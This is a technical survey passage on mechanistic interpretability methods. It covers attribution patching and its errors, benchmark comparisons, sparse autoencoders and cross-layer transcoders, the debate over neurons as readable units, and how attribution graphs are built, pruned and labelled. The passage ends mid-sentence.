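Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One occurs when attention is saturated. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the share going to the first is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, an S-shaped curve where $s$ is the difference between their scores. At $s = 6$ the share is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If a patch lowers $s$ to $-2$, the share falls by 0.88, but a straight-line estimate based on the slope at $s = 6$ gives a fall of only 0.02. They fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the straight-line estimate only for the steps after that.

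The other problem is cancellation. If a component raises $L$ by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the reduction by 10% gives $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, and the component drops down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the estimate, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time.

More recently, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on 14 combinations of models and tasks, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. Most of it came from curvature in the rest of the network, rather than in the patched component. They correct for this with the next term of the Taylor expansion,

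$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. The size of this term relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning. One of the previous-token heads in the indirect-object circuit ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. The warning flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

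The correction doesn't always help much. Applied in five small steps to Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the error from 20% to 4% on the indirect-object task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. In the factual prompts, a random token replaced one word, which may be too large a change for this approach. On one small model, a single large step more than doubled the error.

### Comparing the methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on the same tasks. Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100% as circuits of increasing size, and replaces the rest with values from a second prompt. For each circuit it computes faithfulness $f$, the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. One of the benchmark's two main scores is the average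 of $|1 - f|$ over all sizes, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

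The last method, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, did best overall. Surprisingly, real patching did badly on Qwen, even though it measures the effect of each part exactly. It also did worse than chance at picking out the true connections in a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. They suggest this is because they had to run it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

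Teams in a shared task later that year improved on these results by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

The benchmark's other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. The best method learned a direction in the model's activations from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to split activations into features, did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

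### From a task to a single prompt

All these scores are averages over a task. Wang and colleagues, for example, averaged over 15 sentence templates and both orders of the names.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced each prompt separately with ACC++, a method that needs one run and no corrupted prompt. For a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components, then divides each contribution along the directions that the head's attention is sensitive to. It removes the most influential pieces one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the causes of that attention. ACC++ repeats this process from the components that act directly on the logits back to the input.

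In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear clusters, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they fell into many smaller clusters that followed the wording of the sentence. GPT-2's two clusters shared many components. One was head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, but it received very different signals in each cluster. When the recipient came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads marked "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the name mover used that mark. When the recipient came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

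A language model wrote those descriptions, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had a description that passed a statistical test. The clusters don't depend on the descriptions, and they suggest that the task-level circuit is a good guide to which heads take part in a given answer but a poor one to what those heads pass to each other. ACC++ explains only why heads attend where they do, not what caused an MLP's output.

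Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, look for a minimal set of neurons sufficient for one output. They count a set as sufficient if, with its neurons fixed at chosen values, the model's next token stays the same at least 90% of the time when they alter the prompt in many small ways. To find the set, they rank neurons by their contributions in an attribution graph, add those that improve the result, and then remove any that aren't needed.

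On Gemma-2-2B, fixing an average of 1.5 neurons for sentiment classification, or 2.8 for completing factual statements, was enough to keep the output the same about 92% of the time. Fixing the three to ten top contributors from an attribution graph kept it the same only 31–50% of the time, even after Yu and colleagues tuned the strength, so a large contribution doesn't make a neuron sufficient to preserve the output.

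But Yu and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at 6.5 times the highest value they had recorded for it, so this result has the same weakness as other evidence from steering. In another experiment, they selected neurons using a few Chinese prompts and fixed their activations while the model completed English prompts. The model continued in Chinese 89% of the time, although nothing in the English prompts called for it.

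## Replacing the model's layers with readable features

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads. But in Pythia, MLPs looked up the athlete's sport, so a full trace of "basketball" has to go through them. This is hard because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its thousands of neurons.

Suppose one neuron's activation is $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, where $x$ measures how strongly the residual stream contains some concept. At $x = 0.5$ the neuron is inactive, and a small increase in $x$ changes nothing. At $x = 2$ any increase in $x$ raises the activation by the same amount. The strength of the connection between the concept and the neuron therefore depends on the prompt.

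*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why it is hard to trace features through an MLP layer. A feature is usually a combination of many neurons, so explaining how a feature before the MLP affects one after it requires adding up the effects through all of those neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Patching or taking a gradient gives the total effect for one prompt, but reveals little about the effect on other prompts. For example, a patch might show that a feature for Polish surnames activated a later feature, but not whether Polish surnames always activate it or whether English surnames do too.

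### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It has one hidden layer, with many more units than the activation vector $x$ has numbers:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern, and $z_i$ measures how well $x$ matches pattern $i$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction. The output $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its unit's activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

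$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term measures how far the output is from the original activation. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activation of the units, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The trained SAE rebuilds each activation from a few active units. Many of those units match a recognisable concept, and researchers use them as features.

An SAE learns to reproduce its own input, so it can show which concepts are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. A researcher who trains one SAE before an MLP and another after it still has to work out how the MLP computes the second SAE's features from the first's.

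The reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted into its residual stream predicted text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Nanda replied that it is difficult to convert worse predictions into an equivalent amount of training computation because the right scaling curve is hard to find. Tracing a circuit would take SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

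### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but a different target. It receives the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. It can therefore take the MLP's place, which an SAE can't do. Suppose feature $i$ in one layer's transcoder has decoder vector $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer's has encoder vector $e_j$. At a given token position, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is

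$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If $z_i$ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 1.5. On a prompt where $z_i$ is 0, it contributes nothing, but the dot product is still 0.5. So the formula separates $z_i$, which depends on the prompt, from the dot product, which is the same on every prompt. When an attention head carries information from another position, the formula also includes the head's attention weight and the matrices that determine what it copies.

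The fixed part can help identify a feature without any example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one GPT-2 small feature's encoder vector by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they concluded that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features were as readable as SAE features. They took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and judged each one from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, too small a difference to favour either. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs at combining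 sparsity with accuracy.

### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for every layer, a concept that several MLPs strengthen in turn appears as a chain of near-identical features, one per layer. A cross-layer transcoder can replace the chain with a single feature that reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders greatly simplify the circuits.

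The encoder computes the activations $a^{\ell}$ of the features at layer $\ell$ from the residual stream $x^{\ell}$:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. The decoder then estimates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ by adding up contributions from the features at that layer and every earlier one:

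$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. Researchers train all the layers together, minimising the sum of two losses. The first is the squared difference between the estimates and the true MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$, over all $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$$

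The second is the sparsity penalty, over all $N$ features in each layer:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. Multiplying by the length of this joined vector prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, further activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore approximates a count of the active features.

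Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features for their 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. An average of 88 features were active per token for the 18-layer model, fewer than one in 100,000 of the 10 million available, and 235 for Haiku.

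The method requires many parameters. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a feature at the first MLP needs 17 decoder vectors and a feature at the last needs one, for an average of nine. Adding the encoder vector brings the average to ten vectors per feature, compared with two in an ordinary transcoder.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many features to use, and this choice affects what the features mean. With a larger dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For instance, a single feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. No level of detail is the correct one. In a trace, splitting divides one concept's influence among many small contributions. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar features, such as those they labelled "Michael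 Jordan".

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a transcoder has one feature for basketball players and another for Michael Jordan. Both should be active on Jordan's name. But if the Jordan feature's decoder vector also includes the "basketball player" direction, that feature alone produces the same output, and the general feature can stay inactive.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. If $c = 1$ and the two features each have an activation of 1 and perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1, their total penalty is $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$. The single combined feature gives the same reconstruction with a decoder vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, and its penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$. The general feature then responds to basketball players except Jordan. Someone reading a trace of the Jordan prompt would see no "basketball player" feature and could wrongly conclude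 that the model hadn't represented Jordan as a basketball player.

### The replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with each MLP's output replaced by the cross-layer transcoder's estimate of it. The attention heads work as usual. Errors can build up from layer to layer because the features read a residual stream altered by earlier errors, whereas in training they read the original model's stream.

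The largest replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts at random from an open dataset of text similar to training data. To leave out easy tokens, they kept only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% therefore doesn't apply to ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The match rate rose with the number of features, and it was higher for cross-layer transcoders than for separate transcoders for each layer.

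Even so, the replacement model's output differs from the original model's on half of these prompts. Tracing the replacement model's computation on those prompts would explain an answer that the original model didn't give.

### Matching the original on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record, at every layer and token position, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate:

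$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

They add this error back as a constant. They also freeze every head's attention weights, and the numbers the model divides by when it normalises the residual stream, at their values from the original run. All activations and logits then match the original exactly.

The match is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. Even an untrained transcoder would produce an exact match, because the error term $e^{\ell}$ would supply almost everything. The important quantity is the share of the computation carried by the features rather than the errors. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which the local model's mechanisms match those of the original,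 and they test it by changing features and comparing the effects in the two models.

Fixing the attention weights simplifies the remaining calculation, because each head then only multiplies and adds. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function, so the direct effect of one feature on another is a single well-defined number. These numbers become the edges of an attribution graph. Because the attention weights are fixed, however, the graph can show what a head moved but not why it attended where it did.

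### Trained features or the model's own neurons

Replacement layers would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons were readable. An MLP's neurons account for its entire output, so using all of them leaves no reconstruction error. It also avoids training a second network and the feature splitting and absorption that come with it.

Until recently, the evidence seemed to rule out neurons as readable features. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls two results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

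Ameisen and colleagues write that their tracing method also works with neurons and can still produce useful insights that way. They noticed that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations. But they found that cross-layer transcoders gave clearer and smaller circuits, and that the improvement was large enough to justify the resources transcoders require.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper from the research group Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged the claim about size. They found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features. Their gradient-based method traces circuits through neurons from start to finish, with no trained dictionary.

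Sparse circuits are of little use if nobody can say what the neurons in them do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that a neuron should be interpreted by what it adds to the output rather than by which inputs activate it. Earlier studies looked at the inputs and often found an unrelated mixture. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output, but an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

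In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers, contrary to a common belief that each layer uses its own code. A third objection was that facts are spread over too many neurons to follow. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

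The 1% figure covers only what a neuron adds on a single occasion. In many current models a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, so the same neuron can add its vector or subtract it, and its positive and negative activations may mean different things. A trace also has to explain why the neuron was active on this prompt, and knowing that it adds "John" doesn't explain that.

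Cammarata's essay counts the two signs of a neuron's activation, or "poles", separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the percentages as a rough guide.

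The essay also offers a different explanation for neurons that seem to mix concepts. Superposition predicts that a neuron will combine arbitrary concepts because they rarely occur together. Cammarata argues that a neuron instead starts with one meaning and extends to related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

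Early reactions were mixed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

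Three weeks later, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

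That test is fairly easy, because random text rarely comes near a neuron's topic. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that the researchers considered recoverable. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

The sparsity result came from a single model and may not be typical. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply also points out that Goodfire's figure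 leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from 8% to about 18%.

These counts are far larger than the 88 or 235 features of a cross-layer transcoder, but they meet a stricter standard. The sets of neurons were required to keep the model's predictions almost unchanged on all the test text, while the features reproduced the 18-layer model's top token on only half of a selected set of prompts. Explaining one logit also takes far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction. The reply is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that models are sparse in general than against tracing single answers through neurons. It also didn't test the 90% figure, though that test is planned.

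Neurons have also done reasonably well in practical tests. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that it is unknown whether any of this carries over to the private designs of leading laboratories, but expects at least some of it to.

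Both sides could be partly right if superposition occurs in one part of a model and not in another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater. Linsefors argues that having it in the MLPs as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a result from splitting a model's weights into components, in which the MLPs had fewer active components than neurons. On this view, neurons could serve as the units for tracing through MLPs, but they wouldn't be enough to read everything in the residual stream.

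## How an attribution graph is computed, pruned and read

Once the attention weights and normalisation are fixed and the errors are added back, the local replacement model is a network of features joined by simple connections. An attribution graph records how strongly each part of that network affected the others while the model processed one prompt.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node:

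| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The starting vector of one prompt token | No | Yes |
| Feature | One feature that is active at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP's output, at one position, that the transcoders fail to reproduce | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of one likely next token | Yes | No |

An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

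$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. The weight covers direct effects only, meaning those that don't pass through another feature. Token and error nodes have no activation, so their whole vector counts as the source.

Suppose a feature at the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, and a head at the last position gives that word an attention weight of 0.5. The head's matrices transform the feature's decoder vector, and the result has a dot product of 0.3 with the target feature's encoder vector. This path contributes $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. The edge weight is the sum of the contributions from all such paths, whether they pass through one or more heads or go directly along the residual stream.

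A feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The input, written $h_t$, is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream. The stream is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of earlier MLPs and heads. Each MLP output is a sum of feature contributions and an error. With its attention weights fixed, each head only multiplies and adds earlier streams, which are sums of the same kind. Tracing the heads' contributions back in this way divides the whole stream into pieces that each started at one token, feature or error node. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so, leaving aside constant biases,

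$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

This holds for the feature's input, before the activation function, but not for its activation. If a feature receives 1 from one source and $-3$ from another, its input is $-2$ and its activation is 0. Decomposing the activation would reveal nothing, but the edges decompose the input and so show that the second source kept the feature inactive. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to image generators, decomposes the input for this reason.

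In practice, software finds the edges one target at a time. It places the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the stream, then runs a backward pass through the frozen model. At each earlier node, the dot product of the resulting gradient and the node's output gives the edge weight, so one pass finds every edge into that target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a study of whether Qwen3 models plan words in advance, modifies this method for output nodes. It replaces the encoder vector with the vector that computes the token's logit, minus the average of those vectors over the vocabulary, so anything that raises every logit equally adds nothing to the edge weight.

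### Influence along every path

An edge measures only a direct effect, but a token may affect the output through a long chain of features. To measure the token's total influence, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the weights of each node's incoming edges by their sum. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$.

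Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The matrix $A^2$ holds the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ holds that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum stops after finitely many terms, because edges only run forwards through the model. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of $B$. If there are several output nodes, the influence is an average weighted by their probabilities.

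A small example graph has two tokens (T1 and T2), one feature (F) and two error nodes. F receives 3 from T1 and 1 from an error node. The output receives 2 from F, 1 from T2 and 1 from the other error node.

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input | Source's influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 to F | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| First error to F | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
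| F to output | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T2 to output | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second error to output | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

T1 has no edge to the output, yet it has more influence than T2, which does.

Influence is computed from absolute values, so it measures the size of an effect but not its direction. If the first error contributed $-1$ to F instead of $+1$, every share and influence in the table would stay the same, although F's input would fall from 4 to 2. A reader has to check the original edge weights to see whether a node supported or opposed the answer.

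### Scoring the unexplained part

Error nodes have no incoming edges and no label, so when a path starts at one, the graph doesn't show what the node represents or what caused it. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores that measure how much of a graph avoids error nodes.

The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at tokens rather than errors. In the small graph, tokens account for $0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625$ of the influence and errors account for the remaining 0.375, so the score is 0.625.

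The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs. For every node with incoming edges, it takes the share that doesn't come from errors, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence and the output by 1. F and the output each get 75% of their input from something other than an error, so the score is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.75}{0.5 + 1} = 0.75$$

Completeness gives partial credit to a path that starts at an error but then runs through features. The replacement score gives it none.

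The two scores can differ widely. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model continues with "telephone":

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, but separate transcoders produce longer paths, and each extra step can introduce more error. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. About 60% of the influence is left after 2.3 steps if 80% survives each step, and about 40% is left after 3.7 steps if 78% survives each step. These estimates are rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but they are close to the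 measured replacement scores.

Shorter paths are easier to read but may not match the paths the model uses. In the analogy, the separate transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers, an interaction that the cross-layer graph left out.

A transcoder that reconstructs the MLPs more accurately doesn't always produce a better graph. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report from five organisations, describes an attempt to fine-tune transcoders for GPT-2 so that the replacement model's predictions would be closer to the original's. The gap between the predictions shrank by about 40%, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Similarly, in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), the dictionary with the best graph scores had a slightly larger reconstruction error than one of the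 others tested.

### Pruning

About a hundred features may be active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Most of them hardly matter. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph in two steps:

1. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for 80% of the total.
2. Score each remaining edge by its share of the target's input, multiplied by the target's influence, and keep the top edges until they account for 98% of the total.

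Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. An earlier algorithm by Dunefsky and colleagues worked backwards from the target one step at a time and kept only a fixed number of the strongest paths at each length. Ranking nodes by total influence instead can keep a node that acts through many weak paths.

Ameisen and colleagues chose the 80% threshold by hand as a compromise. They published the effect of different thresholds for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". In the scores they report, removed nodes count as errors.

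| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut, from 236 nodes to 137, lowers completeness by only 0.04, while the cut from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. Even at the default setting, nearly a third of the weighted input to the nodes comes from errors or pruned nodes.

Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training a transcoder with fewer active features. In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues found that combining this with pruning works best. They recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

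### Reading a graph: an invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated the whole process on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation doesn't exist, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym.

The researchers first labelled the features. Features in early layers usually respond to particular words, and the researchers labelled them using the texts that activate them most. Features in late layers often raise the logit of a particular token, so they were given labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label, so the researchers also looked at which other features they connect to. The researchers sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

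They then combined features into supernodes, which are groups of features that play the same role on this prompt. Three features were active on "Digital", each for different capitalisations and contexts of the word. Those differences don't matter here, because the acronym depends only on the word's first letter, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. On a prompt about digital cameras, the same three features might belong in separate groups.

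The simplified graph has three main paths:

- "Digital" activates features for saying D as the first of the missing letters.
- "Analytics" activates a feature for saying A as the second.
- "Group" activates features for saying G as the third.

The D and A paths also feed a "say DA" supernode, and all three lead to "say DAG" and the final logit. Other features, which detect that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already begins with N, also raise the logit. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that attention heads carry there without it passing through another feature.

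"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend. The graph can't show such an effect because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

To test this account in the original model, they multiplied the activations of each supernode's features by $-1$, one supernode at a time, kept the attention weights fixed, and measured the other supernodes and the logit. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA" group, which therefore depends on both words, as the graph predicts.

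Part of this agreement was almost guaranteed. With the attention weights fixed, a direct edge is a fixed linear connection, so changing the source has to change the target's input. The graph also implies that reversing "Analytics" should reduce "say DA" and the logit through the features in between. Those later results are the informative ones because the set-up doesn't guarantee them.

The researchers also had to choose which layers to change, because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers. They held the MLP outputs at their altered values over a range of layers, then let the model run normally after that range. For each supernode, they reported the range with the largest effect on the logit, a choice that favours the graph's predictions.

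Ameisen and colleagues ran a more specific test by varying the end of the layer range, with a large steering factor. In the graph, the "Analytics" features affect the logit mostly through groups in layer 13 and later. If the range extends past those layers, the fixed MLP outputs should stop the later groups from responding. So if the graph is right, the effect should level off before layer 13 and then shrink.

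Multiplying the "say A as the second letter" or "say DA" feature group by $-1$ hardly changed the logit. The group for the second letter contains only one feature, while the group for D contains six. Multiplying that one feature by $-5$ did have an effect, but an effect that requires such a large change is weaker evidence.

### Automating the labels

Labelling and grouping one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically by clustering, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed. Three more recent methods group features using different information.

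*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a method, first released in November 2025, for classifying features by how they respond to a few related prompts. A language model writes four or five variations on the original sentence, and fixed rules sort the features into four roles by where they activate. A feature may detect a specific word, detect a family of related words, respond diffusely to a relationship, or promote a particular output.

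For example, one feature peaked at "is" on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From that prompt alone, it looked like a detector for the word "is". On the variations of the prompt, it peaked at "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so its label under the rules was "say capital".

The method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A published human annotation of the same prompt scored 0.70 and 0.30. But the human annotation included only 21 features, so the method's higher scores mainly reflect that it grouped more features.

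A swap test is better evidence that the groups are meaningful. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to see whether the model would name the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors but 18.9% for painters' first names.

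These figures are generous because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for a strong enough amplification when the default failed. They also searched over strengths for the controls, so the comparison still favours the labelled groups. In 49 swaps towards Texas, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human-made groups 38 times.

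In April 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, introduced a method that groups neurons by their causes and effects. For each neuron, ADAG calculates how much every prompt token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron raises or lowers each likely output. To compare two neurons, it measures the similarity $a$ of their inputs and the similarity $b$ of their effects, replaces negative similarities with zero, and combines them as

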